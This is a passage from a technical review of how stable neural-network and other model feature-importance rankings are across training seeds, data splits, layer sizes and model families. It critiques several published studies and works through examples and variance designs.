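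Matijevic and Yau do not report how often these reversals occur or whether the networks shared their starting weights, so part of the movement may come from the seed. They propose training a single network with a penalty for deviating from the predictions of the resampled ones. On the Framingham data, its SHAP values correlated strongly with those of an ordinary network. That comparison does not show whether a second penalised network, trained on a new sample of people, would produce the same ranking.

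### Why repeated splits look too stable

Repeated splits draw on the same table, so their training sets overlap far more than fresh samples from a large population, which would share almost no rows. Two training sets that each contain a random 80% of the table share about 80% of their rows, because each row in the first has an 80% chance of being in the second. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set leaves out a different fifth of the table, so any two share 75% of their rows.

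A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the gap between two features' scores behaves like an average of small contributions from the individual training rows. If two training sets of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their rows, the gaps they produce have a correlation of $s$. For two features that are equally important in the population, and gaps with a normal distribution, the probability that the two models disagree about the order is

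$$\frac{\arccos(s)}{\pi}$$

| Training sets | Shared rows | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0% | 50% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 75% | 23% |
| Random 80% splits | 80% | 20% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 89% | 15% |

Two features that are equally important in the population would therefore appear in the same order in four out of five comparisons between 80% splits. The splits agree because one feature looks more important by chance in this table, and each training set contains most of the rows responsible. Bootstrap resamples overlap less. Each contains about 63% of the table's distinct rows, so about 63% of the rows in one resample also appear in another.

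Repeating the splits more times does not fix this. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove that the variance of a cross-validated estimate of predictive performance has one part from sampling the data and another from randomly assigning rows to folds. Repeating the splits reduces only the second part. An average importance score is similarly limited, because even a thousand splits of 145 students contain data on only those students.

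The calculation assumes that each row has a small, smooth effect, and neural networks can violate this badly. In the experiment by Black and colleagues, changing one row of the German Credit training data replaced about half of the top five features. A small change early in training can lead to different final weights, much as a new seed would. Overlap between the splits does not reduce this variation. If it accounts for half of the variance in the gap, the flip rate between 80% splits rises from 20% to 37%. Repeated splits therefore understate the effect of the sample more than they understate the randomness of training.

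### Separating seed effects from split effects

Caraker and colleagues compared the two sources of variation by changing one at a time, using boosted trees on the breast cancer data. Fifty seeds on the same rows produced 67 unstable pairs, compared with 45 for the random 80% samples described in the previous section. The paper describes the variation from the data as "comparable or greater", but by this count it was smaller, and the samples overlapped by about 80%. Such a comparison also depends on which split and seed the analyst holds fixed.

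A crossed design avoids that. The analyst chooses several seeds and several training splits, and trains a network for every combination. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) sets out a suitable statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, for separating the effects of training seeds from those of the environments in which it tests its agents. With training splits in place of environments, the gap between two features' scores for seed $s$, split $t$ and scoring run $r$ is

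$$g_{str} = \mu + a_s + b_t + c_{st} + e_{str}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap, $a_s$ the effect of the seed, $b_t$ the effect of the split and $e_{str}$ the scoring noise. The interaction $c_{st}$ accounts for seeds that shift the gap toward one feature on some splits but not on others.

In practice, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a fixed group of rows for scoring, and draw every training set from the remaining rows. Otherwise a new split also changes the patients over whom the SHAP values are averaged.
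2. Train one network for each combination of seed and split, with the same architecture and settings.
3. Score each network at least twice with different background samples, using the same samples for all networks.
4. Estimate the variance of each term, for every pair of features that matters to the claim.

Some software uses the training seed to pick the rows it holds back for early stopping. The analyst should keep those rows the same across seeds, or changing the seed will also change the training data.

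Here are invented gaps between smoking and hypertension, in percentage points, for three seeds and three splits. A positive number means smoking ranks higher.

| | Split A | Split B | Split C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 13 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Seed 2 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| Seed 3 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

In a standard analysis of variance, the split contributes a variance of 34 (81% of the total), the seed contributes 2, and the interaction and scoring noise together contribute 6. These last two can't be separated with a single scoring run. An analyst who used only split A would probably have concluded that smoking always ranks above hypertension, however many seeds they tried, and one who used only split C would have concluded the opposite. Three seeds and three splits are enough to illustrate the method but too few for reliable estimates.

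The variances also show how best to spend a fixed number of training runs. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_t$ splits and $n_r$ scoring runs for each network, the average gap has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{split}}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{split}}}{n_s n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_t n_r}$$

In the example, 100 seeds on one split give a variance of about 34, hardly better than the 42 for a single network. Ten seeds on each of ten splits give 3.7 with the same number of networks. A new seed for each of 100 splits would give 0.42. This is the best of the three designs if the analyst only wants a precise average, but it cannot separate the variation due to seeds from the variation due to splits. None of these figures includes the uncertainty about whether the table represents the population.

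Experiments on predictive performance show a similar benefit from changing the split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) simulated regression data with 100 training rows and compared 20 training runs on one split with 20 runs on different splits. For MLPs, using different splits made the standard deviation of the average score 1.7 times smaller. The paper did not measure feature rankings.

Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, trained neural networks to detect heat stress in 13 coral samples using 90,579 molecular measurements. In a crossed design, Victor divided the samples into three folds in ten different ways and trained with ten seeds on each division. For the network that used all the features, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.050 across seeds and 0.048 across divisions, so the seed and the division affected performance about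 equally.

The seed, which sets the starting weights, affected the choice of features more than the training samples did. Victor also had the networks keep the 1,300 features with the largest gradients, and measured the agreement with the index by Nogueira and colleagues, which averages zero for random selection. When the training samples were the same and the seed changed, the selected features agreed no better than random picks. When the seed was the same and the fold changed, the index was between 0.13 and 0.30, although two training sets in a three-fold division share only half of their samples. This is an extreme case, with so few samples and only 20 rounds of training before the selection. A network that trains for longer on thousands of rows may depend much less on its starting weights.

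## Changing the hidden-layer sizes of a neural network

Adding hidden units or layers changes which functions a network can compute. Two networks of different sizes may therefore rank features differently because one uses a pattern that the other cannot represent. But retraining the same architecture also reorders features, so a different ranking from a new architecture is weak evidence that the architecture matters.

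### How size can change a ranking

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1x_2 + 0.4x_3$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does not help predict the outcome, but together they account for 86% of its variance. A linear model gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ zero weight, so it ranks $x_3$ first. In a model that has learned the whole function, SHAP splits the credit for $x_1x_2$ equally between the two features. Each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, and $x_3$ ranks last at 0.4.

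A hidden unit that sets negative sums to zero can move the prediction in only one direction as $x_1$ rises. The product must go up with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 1 and down when $x_2$ is −1, so a network with one hidden unit cannot fit it. Three units fit the outcome exactly. With $[z]_+$ for a sum $z$ whose negative values become zero, the network is

$$[x_1+x_2]_+ + [-x_1-x_2]_+ + 0.4\,[x_3+1]_+ - 1.4$$

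A network with one hidden layer needs far more units to approximate a product of many features than a product of two. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) proves that $2^n$ units in a single hidden layer are enough to approximate the product of $n$ inputs, or four units for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, prove that the number of units grows exponentially with $n$ with one hidden layer, but only linearly in deep networks. They also give evidence that with $k$ hidden layers the growth is exponential in $n^{1/k}$. For 64 inputs, $n^{1/k}$ is 64 with one hidden layer, 8 with two and 4 with three. Few tabular prediction tasks require the product of ten columns, and these results concern only what a network can represent, so training may still not find the right weights.

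A large network has a different weakness, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in noise columns. With 45 training rows, about 5% of noise columns have a correlation with the outcome above 0.29 or below −0.29. A table with 4,000 noise columns would contain about 200 columns with correlations that strong, and a first hidden layer of 128 units would have 512,000 weights for the noise columns alone.

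MLPs do seem to be vulnerable to uninformative features. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that adding such features widened the accuracy gap between MLP-like networks and tree models, and that removing them narrowed it. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) also found that MLPs overfitted noise columns more than XGBoost did, while the FT-Transformer was about as robust as XGBoost. The problem therefore depends on the type of network. Both results concern accuracy and don't show how high the noise columns place in a feature ranking.

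Layer size also matters when a network has separate branches for different groups of features. If a branch takes in measurements of 2,000 proteins and ends in a layer of 20 units, the rest of the network receives only 20 numbers about the proteins.

### Early rankings from connection weights

Researchers were ranking the inputs of small networks long before SHAP. One method, connection weights, multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products:

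$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_{ik}\,v_k$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $k$, $v_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $H$ is the number of hidden units. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested this measure on simulated data with known feature importance. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, then the most common method in ecology, did worst.

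Connection weights can still fail badly when features interact. In the three-unit network above, $x_1$ scores $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$, and so does $x_2$, although the prediction depends mostly on them. The method also does not extend to deeper networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that such measures were developed for one hidden layer, and that a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when it is inactive. Comparing shallow and deep networks therefore requires a score that depends only on inputs and predictions.

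de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, trained 1,500 networks on 858 bus passengers' ratings of their service. The networks had one hidden layer of 1 to 30 units, with 50 random starts for each size. This could have been an early test of width, and the paper does state that importance varies with the architecture. But de Oña and Garrido scored only the 50 networks with six hidden units, which had the lowest average error, so their results show variation between starting weights alone.

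In de Oña and Garrido's study, a gradient method could give any of the 12 features a relative importance anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. When they averaged the scores over the 50 networks, all four of their methods ranked frequency, speed and information as the top three.

### Freight shipments: three networks, a linear model and two tree ensembles

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared feature rankings across hidden-layer sizes. It used 5,964 records of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies sent to 38 countries by a US aid programme. The models predicted whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship; 75.8% of shipments went by air. The 47 features were four numerical ones (quantity, value, unit price and weight) and yes-or-no columns for the 38 countries and five product groups.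 The study left out freight cost and pack price because these nearly revealed the transport mode.

Three MLPs were trained on about 4,771 rows each. The first has one hidden layer of two units, the second has one hidden layer of eight units, and the third has three hidden layers of 64 units each. With 47 inputs and one output, they have 99, 393 and 11,457 trainable parameters respectively.

The table shows averages over 100 runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on air shipments and the accuracy on other shipments.

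| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Features with much of the importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 77.1% | Destinations, product groups |
| MLP, 2 units | 83.3% | 77.1% | Destinations, product groups |
| MLP, 8 units | 84.4% | 78.2% | Destinations, product groups |
| MLP, 3 layers of 64 | 85.0% | 78.0% | Quantity, unit price, weight, value |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 80.7% | Quantity, unit price, weight, value |
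| Gradient boosting | 86.7% | 80.5% | Quantity, unit price, weight, value |

The small networks' rankings resembled the linear model's, with Nigeria and Zambia ranked highest among the destinations. The deep network's ranking resembled those of the trees. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no column, such as one for a destination, needs only one coefficient, while the effect of a shipment's weight or price may change slope several times. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit adds at most one change of slope along a feature, so the two-unit network can fit at most two.

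The comparison between the eight-unit network and the deep one is the best evidence here that architecture matters. The two networks led to different conclusions about what determines the transport mode, although their accuracy was nearly equal. The deep network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate, a difference of about seven of the 1,193 test shipments, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower. Because the networks differ in both width and depth, the comparison does not show which of these caused the different conclusions.

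The two accounts also differ less than they appear to in the table. Balfaqih and Arief name quantity and the Nigeria column as leading features in every model. In the random forest, the Zambia column lowered the predicted probability of air transport by 27 percentage points for shipments to Zambia, and the Nigeria column raised it by 21 points for shipments to Nigeria. Zambia accounts for only 7% of the records, so its column adds little to an average over all shipments. One-hot encoding also splits the destination into 38 columns that are ranked separately for the top five, and adding up their scores could move "destination" well up the trees' rankings.

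### How stable the freight rankings were

Balfaqih and Arief computed Kernel SHAP values for the first 20 runs, using 100 test shipments per model, 25 background rows from k-means clustering and 400 feature subsets. They then compared the global feature rankings in all 190 pairs of runs. The top-5 Jaccard similarity averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, which corresponds to more than four shared features out of five. It averaged 0.38 for the baseline MLP, which corresponds to fewer than three shared features.

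Balfaqih and Arief do not say which network is the baseline MLP, but it is probably the one with two units. They conclude that "the small MLP" had both the weakest performance and the least dependable rankings, and the two-unit network had the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy also had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across runs, against 0.9 for the other networks, which they interpret as occasional convergence to poor solutions. The baseline's top-5 figure of 0.38 may therefore partly reflect failed training runs. They give no top-5 figure for the other two networks, so the study does not establish whether larger networks have more stable top-5 lists.

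The models ranked differently on Spearman correlation. Logistic regression was the most stable, at 0.917, while the tree ensembles averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Many of the 47 features had importance scores near zero in the tree models, and their order changed from run to run without affecting the top five.

Each run had a new training split, a new seed, new test shipments and new background rows, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed. The choice of shipments alone can change a destination column's rank. A random sample of 100 shipments would include about seven to Zambia on average, but any number from 2 to 12 would be normal.

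Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's scores over the 20 runs before comparing the models. The Spearman correlations between models were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, because most features barely mattered in any of the models. The top-5 Jaccard similarity averaged only 0.44 over the 15 pairs of models, or about three shared features, and ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00.

Balfaqih and Arief used a deletion test to check whether the rankings described the models correctly. They replaced each model's top five features with their training averages and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They repeated the test for LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple linear model to predictions around one row.

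| Features replaced | Average change in probability | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

The average of a yes-or-no column, such as whether a shipment goes to Zambia, is a fraction like 0.07, which no real shipment can have. A second version of the test therefore used values drawn at random from the training data. The change was 19.3 points for SHAP and 5.9 for random features, and SHAP produced a larger change than any of the 20 random orders for every model in every run.

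Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models disagree because they really do use different features. The test supports this for the broad contrast between destinations and shipment attributes, but it is too lenient to confirm individual places in a list. Random picks are easy to beat in this table because 14 of the 38 destinations have fewer than 20 shipments each, so replacing their columns changes almost nothing.

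### Resizing a two-branch network

Claborne and colleagues varied layer widths in networks that combine different kinds of molecular measurements. Their main experiment used measurements of 2,146 proteins and 120 metabolites from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with H1N1 influenza. The network had one branch for proteins and another for metabolites, each with two hidden layers, and a further hidden layer combined their outputs.

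The researchers added between 100 and 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolites. They wanted to know whether the noise would disturb the ranking of the real features, and whether resizing the branches could prevent this. The metabolite branch started with 64 units per layer and the protein branch with either 128 or 512. In the fixed networks these widths stayed the same. In the resized networks, the metabolite branch grew with the noise and the protein branch shrank. Starting from 128, the widths were:

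| Noise columns | Metabolite branch | Protein branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 128 |
| 100 | 86 | 94 |
| 500 | 145 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 195 | 41 |
| 2,500 | 299 | 27 |
| 4,000 | 375 | 21 |

For each setting, Claborne and colleagues used a weighted Kendall's tau to make ten comparisons between a network trained on the original data and one trained with noise. As a reference, they also compared pairs of networks trained on the original data with different seeds.

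With a starting width of 128, the fixed networks' rankings moved further from the original as noise increased. Resizing kept the rankings much steadier, but the resized networks became less accurate on the test samples as noise increased, while the fixed networks remained almost perfectly accurate. A protein branch of 21 units may be too small to learn the useful information in the protein data.

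With a starting width of 512, the pattern reversed and the fixed networks had the steadier rankings. They lost less agreement than the fixed networks that started at 128. No rule such as "widen the branch with more columns" works in both cases.

The results poorly fit Claborne and colleagues' speculation that a smaller network has less room to exploit noise. Resizing enlarged the branch that received the noise, yet it made the rankings more stable at a starting width of 128. Among the fixed networks, the larger ones also had more stable rankings. Each resized network has both new widths and new noise columns, so the comparisons don't separate their effects. Training the resized networks on the original data would show how much the widths alone change the rankings.

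The rankings also varied with the random seed. Some of the features with the best average ranks fell from the top 1% to the middle of the ranking in individual runs, and some that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally came close to the top. The researchers mapped each run's ranking to gene functions to check whether the runs were only substituting molecules with the same biological role. The top ten functions also tended to differ between runs, which is evidence against that explanation.

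### Whether the selected features still predict

Claborne and colleagues also trained networks with various layer sizes on all three kinds of molecule, kept the highest-ranked features from each, and trained random forests on them. On the influenza data, forests using the top 10% of features had an average AUC of 1.00 or 0.98, depending on how the network combined its branches, compared with 1.00 for forests using all the features. On a harder dataset with four classes, the top 10% gave 0.73 or 0.70, compared with 0.70 for all the features.

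Different architectures and seeds can therefore produce different lists that predict about equally well. This evidence is rough because the influenza test set had only 15 samples. With seven in one class and eight in the other, a single wrongly ordered pair lowers the AUC by 0.018. In one setting, the top 75% of features gave an AUC of 0.92, lower than the top 10%, although the larger set contains the smaller one. The study did not report results for random subsets. If many molecules respond to infection, a random 10% of features might predict almost as well as the top 10%, and a high AUC would then be weak evidence that the ranking is good.

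### Importance that comes from the wiring

Some networks connect their units according to biological knowledge, which can favour certain units regardless of the data. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) studies P-NET, which predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. P-NET's hidden units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and two units are connected only if databases link the genes or pathways they represent.

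They replaced the patients' data with artificial inputs that all predicted the outcome perfectly, so any difference in importance had to come from the network's structure. Some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across about 50 retrained networks. Shuffling the outcome labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, also produced repeatable scores, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data.

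A ranking can be stable across seeds because of the architecture alone, and averaging over seeds will not remove this bias. Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for it by comparing each unit's score with its score under shuffled labels. When they trained P-NET on four types of cancer, the correlations between cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the architecture.

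These scores are for hidden units, not input columns. In a standard MLP, every column connects to every unit in the first hidden layer, so no column has a built-in advantage. Feeding groups of columns into separate branches of different widths can create an advantage. Testing a two-branch network with the same artificial inputs would show whether it favours one group of features.

### Testing for an effect of architecture

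To show that architecture changes a ranking, an analyst must find more disagreement between architectures than between seeds, at matched accuracy. Victor's coral study illustrates the risk of skipping the comparison with seeds. Earlier versions reported that proteins dominated gene activity in the networks' rankings, but Victor withdrew that conclusion because of the seed effects described above.

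A suitable test for architectures $A$ and $B$ could work as follows:

1. Fix the scoring setup for all networks, as in the crossed design described earlier.
2. On each of several training splits, train perhaps ten networks of each architecture with different seeds.
3. Check that the two architectures' average errors on held-out rows differ by less than a tolerance set in advance.
4. Within each split, count the features shared by every pair of top-k lists.

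Let $o_{AA}$ and $o_{BB}$ be the average number of shared features for two networks with the same architecture, and $o_{AB}$ the average for two with different architectures. The effect of architecture is the overlap lost by switching:

$$\frac{o_{AA}+o_{BB}}{2} - o_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_f (p_{A,f}-p_{B,f})^2$$

On the right, $p_{A,f}$ is the probability that a network with architecture $A$ has feature $f$ in its top-k list. The equality holds for independently trained networks. If each feature appears equally often in the lists from both architectures, the effect is zero, however unstable the individual lists are. If the two architectures' top-five lists always share three features and differ in the other two, the effect is 2.

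Averaging the two within-architecture figures matters when one architecture is less stable than the other. Suppose that, on average, two large networks share 4.0 of their top five features, two small ones share 3.0, and a large and a small one share 3.4. Changing the architecture seems to reduce the overlap by 0.6 features when the baseline is the large networks alone, but by only 0.1 when it is the average of the two figures, 3.5.

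The analyst can test whether such a difference could be due to chance by shuffling the architecture labels among the networks within each split and recalculating the difference many times. The labels must be shuffled between networks rather than between pairs of networks, because pairs that share a network are not independent. Using the same seeds across architectures does not help, because networks of different sizes have different sets of starting weights.

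The published freight figures are not enough to decide the test, because the similarity of 0.44 between models is for rankings averaged over 20 runs, while the 0.38 for the baseline MLP is for rankings from single runs, which are noisier. Balfaqih and Arief could calculate the missing figures from their 20 rankings per model by comparing pairs from different runs, both within and between architectures. In the multi-omics experiment, the resized networks that started at 128 would fail the accuracy condition.

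The networks must match in accuracy because a less accurate one may have missed a pattern through poor training, and its ranking would then reflect the training more than the architecture. To separate the effects of width and depth, the analyst would also need networks intermediate between the eight-unit network and the deep one. For the freight data, these could be a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and another with three layers of eight units each.

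## Changing the model family

Linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks can reach similar accuracy with quite different functions. Some differences between their feature rankings would remain even with unlimited data, because a linear model cannot represent effects that the other two can. Other differences come from retraining and scoring noise, as in the previous sections. To measure how much the family matters, an analyst has to compare disagreement between families with disagreement within them.

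### Why a linear model credits features differently

In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\bar x_i$ its average. Learning the value of feature $i$ moves the expected prediction by this amount whichever other features are already known, so every order of adding the features gives the same answer.

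A product term changes this. Suppose a tree ensemble or network has learned the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2$. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) splits such a function into separate effects and a joint one, both measured from a baseline. SHAP divides the joint effect equally between the two features if they are independent, according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022). With the averages as the baseline, the result is

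$$\phi_1 = (w_1 + w_{12}\bar x_2)(x_1-\bar x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{12}(x_1-\bar x_1)(x_2-\bar x_2)$$

The first part is linear in $x_1$, so a linear model can reproduce it. The second part depends on both features, and a linear model leaves it out. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which measure this joint effect separately.

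For example, let the outcome be $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best linear model is $3x_1 + 2x_2$, which explains 76% of the variance. A decision tree with four leaves fits the outcome exactly.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Linear prediction | Linear SHAP values | Tree prediction | Tree SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
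| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 and −2 | −1 | 2 and −3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 and 2 | −3 | −4 and 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 and −2 | −3 | −2 and −1 |

In the second row, which covers a quarter of the data, $x_1$ ranks first in the linear model and $x_2$ ranks first in the tree. But the mean absolute SHAP values are 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$ in both models, so their global rankings are identical.

Global rankings can differ too. A linear model may give no weight to a feature that acts only through a product, as in the three-feature example of the previous section. It may also miss a curved effect, even without any interaction. If risk is high at both very low and very high blood pressure, the best straight line may be almost flat, and blood pressure would rank near the bottom.

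### Agreement across 24 datasets

One study measured the disagreement between model families on 24 public datasets, with 208 to 45,211 rows and 4 to 856 features. On each dataset, it trained three gradient-boosting models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, all with default settings, and repeated the training with three seeds. It kept only the test rows that all five models labelled the same way, 68.3% on average, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of each pair of models on each row. Ten pairs on each of 9,351 rows gave 93,510 comparisons.

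The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Among tree ensembles, it was 0.71 to 0.73 between two boosting programs, but only 0.59 to 0.61 between a random forest and a boosting program. On datasets with more than 50 features, the average between a tree model and logistic regression fell to 0.287.

The 93,510 comparisons are far from independent, because each row appears in ten of them and all rows in a dataset share the same few trained models. The gap between tree pairs and tree-linear pairs was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets, and this consistency is better evidence than the number of comparisons.

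On 20 of the datasets, the study also compared the three features with the largest SHAP values. At least one of the three differed in 76.8% of pairs, and all three differed in 8.0%. Among tree-linear pairs, 87.6% differed in at least one feature. Every row contributes six tree pairs and four tree-linear pairs, so about 70% of tree pairs must also have differed, which means the top three usually changed even within the tree family.

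In a case study on income data, XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the labels of 200 people, but the models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. According to the study, a fairness audit might flag sex as a factor in one model and not the other. However, the relationship column has categories such as husband and wife, so XGBoost could use information about sex without ranking sex highly.

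### Networks disagree with each other almost as much

A further experiment added MLPs to the comparison. The last column gives the share of pairs with a Spearman correlation below 0.5.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
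| MLP and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and MLP | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Agreement between two MLPs was 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.509 between an MLP and a tree model. An analyst who finds different top features in an MLP and a tree ensemble might have found nearly as many differences between two MLPs. The study acknowledges that this complicates its claim that model family is the main cause of disagreement.

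Changing family looks more important when the starting point is a tree model, because the rankings from two tree models correlate at 0.717. Measured against the average of the two within-group correlations, the baseline used to test architectures in the previous section, changing family lowers the correlation by 0.13 between MLPs and trees, 0.18 between linear models and MLPs, and 0.25 between linear models and trees.

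Networks do not consistently resemble either tree ensembles or linear models. The deep network in the freight study ranked features much as the trees did, but in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026), networks and linear models relied on a feature that tree ensembles almost ignored. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational-Wave Glitches* (2026) compared several kinds of network with XGBoost. NODE, a network built from layers of tree-like units, matched XGBoost most closely, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.72. Part of the remaining difference may come from the scoring, since the study used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and a separate software library for the networks.

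Tabular foundation models are newer networks pretrained on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new one without the usual training. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested two of them on simulated data with known important features. Both predicted more accurately than each of the boosted-tree models for every type of outcome, but recovered the important features only about as well. This result does not show that the two families' top-k lists agree, because they can recover the important features equally well on average and still make different mistakes.

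### How much of the gap comes from the family

The 24-dataset study treats models as equivalent on a row if they give it the same label. Models that give the same labels can still be different functions, since one may give an applicant a 51% probability of default and another 99%. In the two-feature example, if the analyst labels every prediction above 2 as "high", the linear model and the tree give every row the same label, although their predictions always differ by 2.

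Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models. Its error rate is a fifth higher than XGBoost's. The study places all five models in the Rashomon set, but a proportional tolerance of 5% would exclude logistic regression on these averages. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect patterns that logistic regression missed rather than a second, equally good account of the data.

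The study also used different scoring methods, TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. Scores varied far less between repeated Kernel SHAP runs than between models, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences between models. But repeated runs cannot reveal a systematic difference between the two methods. TreeSHAP also has an interventional and a conditional version, and Sarpong and Commey warn that these can produce contradictory explanations when features are correlated.

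Comparing two models that compute the same function can isolate the effect of scoring. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a network into an equivalent tree and scores both. On a linear dataset, the SHAP scores differed by 2.3% and the LIME scores by 20% on average. Changing only the model family therefore had little effect on SHAP scores there, so large differences between families should come from the functions they learn or from different scoring settings.

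The 24-dataset study applied one scoring method, LIME, to all its models on five datasets. The average correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models. This gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all the datasets. The study's explanation is that LIME's linear approximation makes the families look more alike. Using the same method for every model may also have reduced the gap, and the results don't separate the two effects.

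### Why XGBoost agreed perfectly with itself

The study presents a further experiment on 20 datasets as its strongest evidence. With the training split fixed, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. The study concludes that training variation explains none of the disagreement between model families.

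The perfect score almost certainly arises because the default settings produce the same model for every seed. According to XGBoost's documentation, each tree uses all the rows and columns by default, so changing the seed has no effect. Caraker and colleagues give 0.8 as the default share of rows, but their test without sampling, described earlier, also produced identical rankings.

A more informative experiment would let XGBoost sample rows for each tree, or train each model on its own bootstrap resample. It would then compare agreement between two XGBoost models with agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression. The average agreement of 0.676 between different tree ensembles is a more realistic baseline than 1.000, and it still leaves a considerable gap.

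### What the theorem shows

The study supports its results with a theorem for the case where the true relationship contains an interaction. As the amount of data grows, agreement within a family approaches 1, while agreement between tree and linear models stays below 1 by an amount proportional to the interaction's strength.

Interactions can cause lasting disagreement, as the two-feature example shows, but the theorem is too strong. If the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in the example is 0.5 instead of 2, the tree's SHAP values have magnitude 2.75 or 3.25 for $x_1$ and 1.75 or 2.25 for $x_2$. The tree and the linear model then rank the features identically in every row, despite the interaction.

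The proof that models in the same family converge also has a gap. It derives equal SHAP values from equal labels, but Black and colleagues constructed classifiers that predict the same labels with very different outputs. The theorem also requires two families that differ in the functions they can approximate. Large enough tree ensembles and networks can both approximate almost any function, so the theorem predicts no permanent disagreement between them, yet the study cites the disagreement between MLPs and trees as confirmation.

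### From single rows to global lists

The correlations in the 24-dataset study all compare rankings for single rows, so they do not measure how often a published global list would change. Averaging over rows can remove disagreements, as it did in the two-feature example. Global rankings in other studies have agreed much more closely. In the freight study, for instance, the correlations between different models' averaged rankings were all above 0.8.

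The signs of the SHAP values may add to the difference. The study's code for a related score correlates the signed values, so a feature that strongly lowers a prediction ranks last instead of near the top. If the main comparisons did the same, they measured agreement about the direction of each effect as well as its size.

For decisions about individuals, the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of models for one row is more useful than a global average. When this score was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds were chosen on the same data used to test them, so they may work less well on other data.

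### Twenty-one models and four features

*Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (Mahdian, Ender and Pardy, 2026) compared global feature rankings from 21 models, including linear models, tree models, neural networks, kernel methods and a nearest-neighbour method. Electrospinning uses an electric field to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. The models predicted average fibre diameter in 96 experiments from solution concentration, voltage, flow rate and distance to the collector.

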